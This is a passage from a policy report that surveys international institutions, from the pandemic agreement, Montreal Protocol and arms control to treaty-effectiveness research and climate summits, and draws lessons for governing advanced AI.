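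Despite this apparent success, negotiators had put off the hardest part. An annex still has to settle how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return when companies use these to make vaccines, tests and treatments. Developed countries have pushed for anonymous access to the sequences, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported in July 2026. Under that arrangement, developing countries could hand over the data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines.

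The annex missed its original deadline of May 2026. One of the chairs said an extension would get countries to an agreement (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). In September, some delegations still saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). A ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Governments have recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), and three more sessions are planned between January and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026).

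Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement comes into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification, according to WHO. If the annex passes in May 2027 and ratification takes KEI's median time, it will apply from early 2029, about nine years after WHO declared the emergency.

Governments were faster to amend the International Health Regulations, an older set of binding rules on reporting outbreaks. They agreed the amendments in June 2024, and these came into force in September 2025 for every country that had not opted out. As with the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, no country could delay the others by failing to ratify.

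### What the faster cases have in common

Writers on the subject often say that international institutions are built quickly when harm is visible and a body is already in place. Both seem to help, but the pandemic negotiations were slow even though the harm was visible and WHO had existed since 1948.

A better explanation is the number of countries whose agreement mattered. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to come into force, but the ratifying countries had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. A small group of industrial economies could meet that condition. Twenty governments set the direction for bank rules after 2008. The pandemic agreement needs 60 ratifications, and nearly 200 countries have a say in its annex.

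Cost also mattered. Chemical companies, including DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes, so a ban would not ruin them. The treaty's designers made it expensive to stay out and fairly cheap to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which stopped factories from simply moving, and developing countries got extra time and a fund to help with the switch, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. They had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, 14 years longer than developed countries. The conventions after Chernobyl cost almost nothing. Banks did have to pay for Basel III, but governments had just rescued many of them with public money, and the rules came in gradually.

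For AI, the small number of decisive actors is encouraging, at least while a few countries control most of the computing power. But AI companies have more to lose than CFC producers, who could sell another gas. A company that gives up building the most capable models has nothing comparable to sell, and its government may also fear losing a military advantage.

In these five cases, speed seems to have depended more on how many countries had to agree and how much they had to give up than on how terrible the event was. But five cases are too few to separate these causes properly, and these five are famous partly because governments acted.

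### The argument that AI rules will need a crisis

In a paper for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international AI governance has failed because the leading powers have too little reason to cooperate, and that better summits or clearer principles will not change this. They say rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, for example if the financial system freezes, autonomous weapons misfire or people lose control of an AI system. They do not want a crisis, and they expect one to produce good rules only if governments have prepared for it.

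Their mechanism begins with what political scientists call a *focusing event*, a rare and highly visible shock that concentrates harm and holds public attention. The shock exposes risks that experts already knew about, and leaders who thought action too expensive change their minds. A small number of officials or experts then temporarily gain authority and can get around the usual vetoes. They mostly use existing laws and organisations because there is no time to build new ones. The changes last if enough of the important players still benefit once the panic is over. Otherwise public attention fades and the old interests regain their influence.

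The paper tests this on three crises. The 2008 financial crisis hurt all the major economies, regulators understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks had the authority to act. The response to COVID-19 went badly because governments blamed each other, experts became politically divisive, and the WHO could not enforce anything.

The third case is WannaCry, malicious software that in May 2017 locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain strengthened its arrangements for responding to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit the attack with helping to clarify which targets are off limits in cyberspace, though they acknowledge in a footnote that UN experts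 had developed those norms by 2015. The attack may still have made governments take the norms more seriously.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, puts the case more strongly in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), arguing that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks at Ypres. In each case the disaster came first, but these examples do not show that disasters bring rules quickly. The German army used chlorine gas at Ypres in 1915, and the treaty that provides for chemical weapons inspections did not come into force until 1997.

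### Leicht's case for reactions over advance agreements

Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion from current politics. Leicht thinks agreements before powerful AI arrives are close to impossible, and he wants people working on them to prepare for what governments will do afterwards.

His first reason is that no major power needs such an agreement enough. The United States can regulate most frontier AI at home if it wants to. Both the United States and China would have to reveal secrets about their models to show that they were complying, and smaller countries have little leverage over either.

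Leicht also doubts that foreign ministries understand what is at stake. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips, India and much of the EU reacted mildly. He takes this as evidence that their diplomats had not grasped how much the chips could matter. This is plausible, though a government may also react mildly because it expects the next administration to drop the policy, as the Trump administration did.

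His most interesting reason is that negotiations take years, and governments will change their minds about AI several times in that period. A deal officials have worked out on consumer protection loses its value when ministers start to see AI as a question of jobs or national security. He cites the EU's AI Act, which nearly collapsed after chatbots became popular and heads of government took an interest.

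Leicht therefore expects narrow deals that leaders improvise at late-night summits. A deal might follow a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen, or an AI race that has become too expensive for the countries winning it. He recommends that researchers think of as many triggers as possible and draft short, modular proposals for each, so that a minister can adopt one part without the rest. He also wants experts to brief countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, in advance.

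His historical examples fit this only partly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number of battleships without a new disaster, because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The Iran nuclear deal took until 2015, 13 years after an opposition group exposed the secret programme. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States pulled out in 2018, two years after the deal took effect, while Iran was still complying.

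Drafting treaties in advance and holding them until a crisis also has a problem. Wilkinson and colleagues, who recommend this approach, say that governments must settle the main obligations, the language and the means of implementation at the drafting stage. But if rival governments could agree on all that, they would already have much of the advance agreement that Leicht considers impossible. If only experts have agreed, leaders may reject the draft when the crisis comes. The guidelines that the IAEA published before Chernobyl suggest a workable middle course. They were not binding, but they gave diplomats most of a treaty text when they needed one.

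The Montreal Protocol is the best reply to Leicht's point about timing. Its members' views of the problem changed a great deal after 1987, and they used the treaty to tighten the limits rather than abandoning it. An early agreement can survive such a change if it includes a quick way to revise it. But governments still need an incentive to agree to the first version.

### Crises that led to bad rules, or to none

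International rules made in haste can be harmful or unjust. Leicht gives the example of the Treaty of Versailles, where public anger at Germany overrode expert advice, with terrible consequences. Wilkinson and colleagues count the attacks of 11 September 2001 among the crises that changed international governance. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council issued a binding order for every UN member to freeze terrorists' funds, although governments had no agreed definition of terrorism. The Council also expanded a blacklist of people who lost access to their money without a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice found that the EU had violated the rights of one of them, a Saudi businessman. The Council did not create an independent office to review such cases until the end of 2009.

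Rules made after a crisis also tend to favor those who help write them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries suffered from the 2008 crash but had little say in the reforms. An AI crisis could leave most of the world in the same position.

Crises that led to institutions may be easier to remember than those that did not. Suppose a crisis preceded eight of ten major international institutions, but there were 40 crises of a similar size in the same period. Only one crisis in five would then have led to an institution. These numbers are invented, but a government that plans to act after a crisis needs to know how often crises actually lead to institutions, and nobody seems to have worked it out. After a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, governments took until 1993 to adopt an international convention on major industrial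 accidents, and few countries have ratified it. Wilkinson and colleagues include COVID-19 as a failure and mention climate change as another, so they did not choose only successes. But they did not study agreements that came without a crisis.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there, and it came into force within ten months of adoption, according to KEI's dates. The ban was easier to accept because missiles on land and in submarines were better for delivering nuclear weapons, so the superpowers gave up very little. A warning can also be enough to change a government's position. Chesterman reports that in 2026, after Anthropic released a preview of its Claude Mythos model, worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to provide for official scrutiny of frontier models before release. The scheme is voluntary and the tests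 are classified, but the administration had opposed most AI regulation.

The most serious objection to relying on a crisis is that the first AI disaster may be too big. It has to be bad enough to make Washington and Beijing cooperate, but not so bad that they can't. An event in that range is possible, and perhaps likely, but nobody can count on it coming before an irreversible one. The cause also has to be clear, and the harm has to fall on both sides. If an AI system gave one country a sudden military success, its rival might speed up its own program, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. Detailed rules would take time even after an ideal crisis. The Basel III banking rules began to apply more than four years after Lehman Brothers failed.

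It would be far better for governments to learn from a near miss than from a disaster. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a direct hotline (June 1963), and a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground had come into force (October 1963). But the two leaders had lived through the crisis themselves, so they already knew how close it had come to war. An AI near miss might happen inside a company's systems, and governments could then learn from it only if the company noticed it and told them.

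## Do international agreements achieve what they are meant to?

Agreements on trade and finance usually achieve what they are meant to, but in most other fields researchers have struggled to find any effect. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched about 24,000 records for studies that measured the effects of a treaty among three or more countries. They found 224 and pooled the 82 that reported their results in enough detail, which gave them 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

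The treaties dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, or trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. The other five groups showed no measurable effect, and some treaties seemed to do harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including increases in child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by two members of the team (Poirier and Hoffman), lists the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade among the treaties that seemed to reduce child labour.

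Trade flows, torture and nitrogen oxide emissions have no common unit, so the team converted every result to a Z-statistic, which compares an effect with the random variation in the data. The results could then be averaged, but a Z-statistic doesn't show how much each one matters, so a treaty that slightly raised trade could score as well as one that saved thousands of lives.

"No measurable effect" means that the margin of error included zero. The treaties may have done nothing, or the studies may have been too few or too imprecise to tell, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge for some of them. An average can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol. Still, after talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argued in *Nature* that many environmental treaties lead to plenty of meetings and decisions but little real-world change (Utrecht University's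 *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*).

### Enforcement, size and timing

Hoffman and colleagues compared four ways of holding governments to a treaty. Transparency rules make governments share information, oversight bodies monitor them, complaint procedures hear grievances, and enforcement punishes violations, for example with financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only treaties with enforcement did better. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that without enforcement, future treaties in these fields are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

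The evidence that enforcement mechanisms make treaties more effective is limited. Only two of the five environmental treaties studied had such mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. The evidence therefore cannot show whether enforcement works in security treaties, which are probably the closest precedent for an agreement on advanced AI.

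Governments also decide whether a treaty includes enforcement. Enforcement will look more effective than it is if they accept it mainly when they already intend to comply, and less effective than it is if they insist on it mainly when they expect others to cheat.

Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but these treaties worked with or without them, according to Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* This may be because countries can partly enforce trade agreements themselves by raising their own tariffs when a partner does, whatever the treaty provides. They have no equally simple response when another government breaks a treaty by torturing prisoners.

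Treaties negotiated among many countries tended to do worse, and Poirier mentions that groups of fewer than about five were more successful. When more governments have to agree, they may weaken the text until everyone can accept it. But small groups are often like-minded, so they might have cooperated well anyway. Size also cannot be the whole explanation, because treaties negotiated through the World Trade Organization, which has more than 160 members, did well.

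The measured effects were also larger around the time of signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating changes governments' behaviour more than the legal obligation does, because officials from different countries meet often and the press pays attention. *Before ratification*, a study of when treaties affect domestic policy, offers another explanation. A government that wants a treaty may change its policies early to please influential groups in a partner country, so that the partner ratifies too. Studies that measure changes only from ratification onward would miss this effect.

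### What would have happened without the treaty?

To measure a treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They cannot assign countries to treaties at random, as they can assign patients to treatments in a clinical trial. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) tried two substitutes for random assignment in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, using data on cigarette consumption in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015.

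They first calculated how fast consumption per adult was changing before governments adopted the tobacco treaty in 2003, then checked whether the pace changed afterwards. They also built a model that predicted each country's consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development. They chose the model using data from before 2003 and compared its predictions for later years with actual consumption.

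Neither method showed that the worldwide decline in smoking had sped up. Starting the count in 1999, when negotiations began, or in the year the treaty became binding on each country did not change the result. After 2003, adults in high-income and European countries smoked on average over 1,000 fewer cigarettes each year than the model predicted, while those in low- and middle-income and Asian countries smoked over 500 more.

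The treaty's policies, including smoking bans, advertising bans and higher taxes, still work when countries fully implement them. The treaty may not have made enough countries do so, or tobacco companies may have put more effort into poorer countries as richer ones became stricter. It is also possible that smoking would have declined more slowly without the treaty. Both methods assume that pre-2003 patterns would have continued, which nobody can check.

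The tobacco study is more careful than most. It cites a review of the quantitative research on international law that found only one earlier study with a comparable design. Studies more commonly compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, but countries choose which treaties to join. If governments join a human rights treaty when they are already becoming less repressive, it will seem to work even if it does nothing. If repressive governments join to improve their reputation, it will seem to do harm.

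Studies of the Convention Against Torture have produced conflicting results. One found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that the treaty made torture more likely. The legal scholars Chilton and Posner warn that researchers can wrongly credit human rights treaties with improvements. A country usually ratifies a treaty only once, and its human rights record changes slowly, so researchers can easily mistake a long-term trend for the effect of joining.

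The apparent harm from the Convention on the Rights of the Child deserves similar caution. Almost every country has joined, which leaves hardly any non-members for comparison. Some of the evidence comes from members' worse human rights ratings from Amnesty International, but ratings can also fall because monitors look harder or raise their standards.

A treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster is even harder to evaluate. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of a major war from 2 to 1 per cent. The chance of 50 years without such a war then rises from about 36 to about 60 per cent. After 50 peaceful years, someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the treaty works this well or does nothing should be only about 62 per cent confident that it works. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lack of statistical evidence is little reason to think that treaties against catastrophes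 fail, though it is no reason to think that they work.

### High compliance and shallow promises

Governments can keep the promises they make in an agreement without achieving its purpose. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes (1993) mention this case in *On Compliance* but still think compliance is worth studying, since governments usually design treaties to reduce a problem.

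Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers, doubt that anyone can measure how well states comply in general. They ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think it reasonable to assume that states tend to comply, because governments do not have time to reconsider every commitment, officials are used to following rules, and states seldom agree to a treaty that ignores their interests. They add that when a state breaks a treaty, the wording may have been unclear or the government may have lacked the means to comply. They therefore prefer to help governments comply, settle disputes and make every state's behaviour visible. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

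Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that compliance may be high because treaties require so little. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts to find out whether budget cuts have hurt the district's orchestras. She hears few mistakes, although the orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can do the same by signing treaties they know they can keep.

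On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show why deep treaties need enforcement, Downs and colleagues imagine two countries that each have tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other can suspend the agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

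The limit exists because countries care somewhat less about the future than the present. In the model, each period counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. If a cheater loses *L* in each period that the treaty is suspended, a permanent suspension is equivalent to an immediate loss of *L* × (0.95 + 0.95² + …), or 19*L*. Even a permanent suspension therefore fails to deter cheating when the immediate gain is more than 19*L*.

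The results of the 2022 review fit this argument fairly well. If states mostly sign shallow treaties, researchers should find good compliance and little effect. But Downs and colleagues do not show that governments would accept the stronger enforcement that deep treaties need. Chayes and Chayes also make a good point that negotiation can change what governments think their interests are. A modest treaty may then lead to a deeper one, as happened with the Montreal Protocol, although its trade restrictions also made it costly to stay out.

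Making a treaty stricter may also drive countries away. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues think the usual view, that more demanding treaties attract fewer members, is too simple, because different parts of a treaty have different effects. They expect that specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement will put countries off, while financial or technical help, dispute settlement and a permanent secretariat will attract them. A treaty could combine strict rules with enough help to make joining worthwhile. That would probably do more to persuade a country that needs help than a great power that already leads in AI.

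### AI agreements that rely on transparency

Hoffman and colleagues could not link transparency to better results. An AI agreement would rely on transparency alone if it only required countries and companies to publish test results and report incidents, steps similar to those in existing voluntary codes. In the earlier calculation about two countries in a race, the deterrent was *q* × *P*, the chance of catching a violator times the penalty. Transparency raises *q*, but the deterrent is still zero if there is no penalty.

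Chayes and Chayes argue that discovery can reduce the benefits of cheating even if nobody imposes a sanction. A country that secretly builds a weapon gains less if its rival finds out in time to build one too. So transparency may work better between military rivals than for human rights, where other governments lose little when one of them breaks the rules. But a country that discovers a violation of an AI agreement would naturally respond by racing as well, which the agreement was supposed to prevent. And if the violator has already gained a decisive lead, the discovery comes too late. The tariff model has the same weakness, since it assumes that the victim can still retaliate in the next period.

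Transparency alone is most promising if governments mainly need reassurance that their rivals are holding back too. Where they need deterrence, national law could supply some of the penalties, since a government can fine a company that hides an incident or falsifies a safety test even if no international body can. An international agreement could set common reporting rules and leave punishment to each country, much as the Basel III rules do for banks. This would constrain companies more than it would constrain governments, which can exempt their own military projects or decline to punish a favoured company.

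Governments should also plan from the start how to tell whether an AI agreement works. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) points out that many environmental treaties already require their members to evaluate the results. For AI, it would help to begin recording incidents and near misses before the rules take effect, since near misses are more common than disasters and provide more data. But the number of reports may rise at first simply because companies have started to look for problems, so anyone who judges the agreement by that number alone could wrongly conclude that it had made AI more dangerous.

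## How are institutions coping with great-power conflict and climate change?

In 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired, and the annual UN climate summit ended without an overarching decision for the first time since 2009. The two failures had largely different causes. Arms control set precise limits and inspectors checked them, but it depended on two governments that no longer trusted each other. Climate negotiators have had more than thirty years and settled science to work with, but almost no way to make a country comply.

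### New START and how it ended

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It limited *strategic* weapons, the long-range ones that the United States and Russia would use against each other's territory. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers, including those not in service. FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that without the limit on launchers, a country could have kept spares and quickly brought them into use. The treaty did not cover shorter-range weapons or warheads in storage.

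SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* describes how the treaty let the US and Russia each make 18 inspections a year on the other's territory and had them exchange data twice a year. On a typical visit to a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false declaration might be discovered. A country that cheated also risked the other leaving the treaty and building up its own forces. US officials say both countries met the limits by 2018 and stayed within them, though the evidence for the later years is weaker.

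The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, then let the deadline pass.

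Trump wants the next agreement to include China, which has more than 600 warheads, about three times as many as in 2020. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and China wants them to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. It is hard to see what limit all three would accept, because an equal limit at the last agreement's level would let China build many more weapons, and a freeze would hold China to a fraction of what the others have.

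The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls this useful but badly insufficient. The three countries made the same declaration with Britain and France in 2022, and all five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. No negotiations are under way. Xi also proposed a channel for communicating in a crisis. This may be more promising, since the three countries could set one up without agreeing on numbers of weapons.

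Even if relations improved, restoring the old system would take time. FAS points to funding cuts at the State Department and the offices in charge of nuclear non-proliferation and intelligence, which leave the United States with fewer people and less money to carry out a new agreement.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's third failed review

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review it. In 2026 diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York negotiating an eight-page final document. On 22 May the conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced that they could not agree on it, so the review failed, as the previous two had.

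The biggest obstacle to agreement at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a sentence in paragraph 15 of the draft, which said that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to accept the sentence, and also objected that negotiators had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. The argument was mostly about who was to blame, since Iran had already promised as a member of the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons and the sentence would have added little to its legal obligations.

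Earlier reviews failed over other regional disputes. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the reviews should not focus on regional issues, even if members cannot ignore them. That would help, but under a consensus rule any member that cares enough about a regional issue can block agreement on everything else. Leaving out Iran might not have saved the 2026 document either. Viet said more than one section had caused difficulties, and Khotcholava (2026) finds in *The fault lines that persist six months on* continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

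Consensus also gives the chair a lot of discretion. Viet said he saw there was no consensus and never put the document forward, so no single state had blocked it. He said he had other options but wanted to remain neutral.

The treaty remains in force without a final document, although Viet called the failure disastrous for it. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and their obligations and the IAEA's inspections continue whether or not a review succeeds. Members still expressed general support for the treaty at the conference.

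The longer record is also better than the recent conferences suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, a decline that NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, attributes partly to arms control treaties.

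The treaties were only one reason that few countries built nuclear weapons and that the number of warheads fell. American security guarantees gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb. Much of the fall in warheads came as the Cold War ended, when Washington and Moscow wanted fewer weapons anyway and made some of the cuts without a treaty. Still, a government is more likely to make deep cuts if it can check that its rival is doing the same, and the treaties allowed those checks.

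### The Security Council veto

If the IAEA reports that a country has broken its nuclear commitments, the UN Security Council decides how to respond. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the UN's monitoring of sanctions on Iran. Eleven of the 15 members voted for it and two abstained, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*. The veto is the main weakness in the enforcement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because one permanent member can block any collective response even when inspectors do their work well.

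The Security Council's permanent members have cast 320 vetoes since 1946, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia account for 156 of them and the United States for 94. Vetoes became less common after the Cold War but have since become more frequent. In 2024 they blocked seven draft resolutions, the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia cast four of that year's vetoes, the United States three and China one. In 2025 the United States cast two vetoes over Gaza, and Russia cast two over Ukraine. These counts probably understate the veto's effect, because diplomats often do not propose a resolution that they expect a permanent member to veto.

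In 2022 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a debate whenever a permanent member of the Security Council used its veto. UNU, the UN's university, counts 20 vetoes between then and the end of the Assembly's eightieth session in 2026. Fourteen led to a debate under the new procedure, and the Assembly took up the other six in emergency sessions. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, opened one of the debates in April 2026, after vetoes of a resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, and said the procedure was meant to increase accountability. Having to explain a veto in public may embarrass a government, but the debate doesn't overturn the veto.

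Without the veto, the other members of the Security Council could order sanctions or military action against a nuclear-armed great power, and might start the war that the Council exists to prevent. The great power might also leave the UN, as Japan left the League of Nations in 1933 after the League condemned its occupation of Manchuria. But the veto also means that the Council can do least about conflicts that directly involve a great power, which are the most dangerous.

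### Three routes from tension to catastrophe

Stephen Clare tried to estimate how dangerous great-power conflict is in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022). He examines how tension between the United States, China, Russia and India could lead to an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Clare's first concern is that tension between great powers makes it harder for them to work together on pandemics, climate change or new technology. Hostile governments may also rush dangerous weapons into use because they fear that a rival will use them first. He gives the example of treaty talks on autonomous weapons, which the United States and Russia reportedly held up. But he says tension could also reduce risk in some ways. Governments that don't coordinate are less likely to all make the same mistake, and a frightened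 government may invest in defences.

The second route is war itself. Clare puts the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers before 2100 at about 35 per cent, and of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10 per cent. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, so a war would have to be more than 30 times as severe to kill everyone. Clare puts the chance of a war that severe at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He thinks future weapons are a much greater danger than nuclear ones, partly because he is not convinced that a nuclear war would cause a severe enough global winter.

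On the third route, humanity survives the war, but then the winner imposes a permanent tyranny, or a second disaster such as a pandemic strikes before civilisation recovers. Clare puts the chance of each at around 1 in 10,000, even if a war occurs.

Altogether, Clare estimates a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from great-power war by 2100, and more than 99 per cent of this risk comes from new weapons. A rough calculation illustrates this, assuming a 60 per cent chance that someone invents weapons more destructive than today's and using the midpoints of his ranges for the other steps.

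| | Chance of invention | Chance of use, if invented | Chance of existential catastrophe, if used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With a great-power war** | 60% | 50% | 13% | about 4% |
| **Without one** | 60% | 17.5% | 7.5% | about 0.8% |

Great-power war makes an existential catastrophe about five times as likely. With a 35 per cent chance of war, the overall risk is just under 2 per cent, and more than a quarter of that comes from scenarios without such a war. Even an institution that kept the peace perfectly would therefore leave a significant part of the danger, because accidents with new weapons can also happen in peacetime.

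These numbers are rough. Clare has no academic background in international relations, and he expects some of his probabilities to change tenfold with more research. Several academics he consulted disliked the model because it leaves out smaller states and the way new weapons can increase tension. Clare also left lost cooperation out of the total because he was too uncertain about its effect.

Lost cooperation is the route that matters most for judging institutions, and the evidence on it is mixed. Clare suggests that the number of vetoes each year may be a weak indicator of international tension, and by that measure tension has risen. The expiry of New START also fits his account. But rivals can cooperate even when relations are bad. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s. Each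 wanted these results for its own reasons, and neither had to give up much to get them.

### How pledges under the Paris Agreement work

Climate negotiators tried binding targets before pledges. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted legal limits on their emissions, and a country that missed its limit was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada, which was far over its limit, withdrew before anyone could apply the penalty.

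The Paris Agreement of 2015 therefore requires much less of governments. Each government writes its own pledge, called a *nationally determined contribution*, and every five years submits a new one that is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Governments are legally required to submit pledges and report their emissions, but not to achieve what they pledged. Experts review the reports, and a committee can advise a country that falls behind but cannot punish it. Every five years a *global stocktake* compares the combined effort with the agreement's goal, which is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and try to limit it to 1.5°C. The next one is due in 2028. The hope is that publicity and pressure from other governments will make each round of pledges stronger.

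The latest round of climate pledges was late and inadequate. Pledges were due in February 2025, but by September only 64 parties had submitted or announced one, according to Carbon Brief's *New country climate plans ‘barely move needle’ on expected warming*. About two-thirds of countries have now done so. UNEP calculates that these pledges, if governments fully carry them out, would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The path closest to the 1.5°C goal requires a 45 per cent cut, three to four times as much. Even on that path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling.

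### Antalya

The 31st UN climate summit, COP31, in Antalya, Türkiye, ran almost 50 hours past its scheduled end on 20 November 2026. The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reported that governments could not agree on the Antalya Pact, a pair of *cover decisions* meant to give political direction to their work under the Paris Agreement. The last comparable failure was in Copenhagen in 2009, when governments only "took note" of an accord that a few leaders had negotiated.

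The main dispute was over fossil fuels, which governments had agreed to move away from at the 2023 summit in Dubai. More than 130 countries wanted to repeat this commitment in Antalya, but Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed stronger wording, according to allAfrica. The first draft included the commitment, but the final draft referred to the Dubai agreement without mentioning fossil fuels. It also proposed capturing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, which critics saw as an excuse to keep burning oil and gas.

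The other big dispute was about money. Developing countries wanted more of it for *adaptation*, such as flood defences and crops that survive drought. An earlier draft set a target of at least 120 billion dollars a year by 2035. The final draft replaced this with an ambition to triple the funding, but gave no starting figure for the increase.

The EU, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the final text, so countries that wanted stronger commitments, rather than the oil producers, stopped the deal. According to Down To Earth, the EU argued that reaching a consensus did not justify a weak result. Under the consensus rule, each side can block the other, so the chair keeps removing whatever anyone objects to until the text is too weak for the countries that most wanted one.

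Members of the UN climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, because some feared being outvoted. They decide nearly everything by consensus, although what counts as consensus is partly up to the chair. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair declared consensus over Bolivia's objection, which would have been harder to do if the EU had objected.

The summit still produced some agreements. Governments adopted a decision on adaptation, which included a task force to continue work on 59 indicators of progress. They extended a programme on helping workers and communities through the energy transition until November 2029 and agreed to set up a separate body for this work in stages, but did not settle its functions. They could not agree to extend the programme on cutting emissions. Outside the formal decisions, more than 90 countries backed an initiative to use more electricity in place of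 other fuels.

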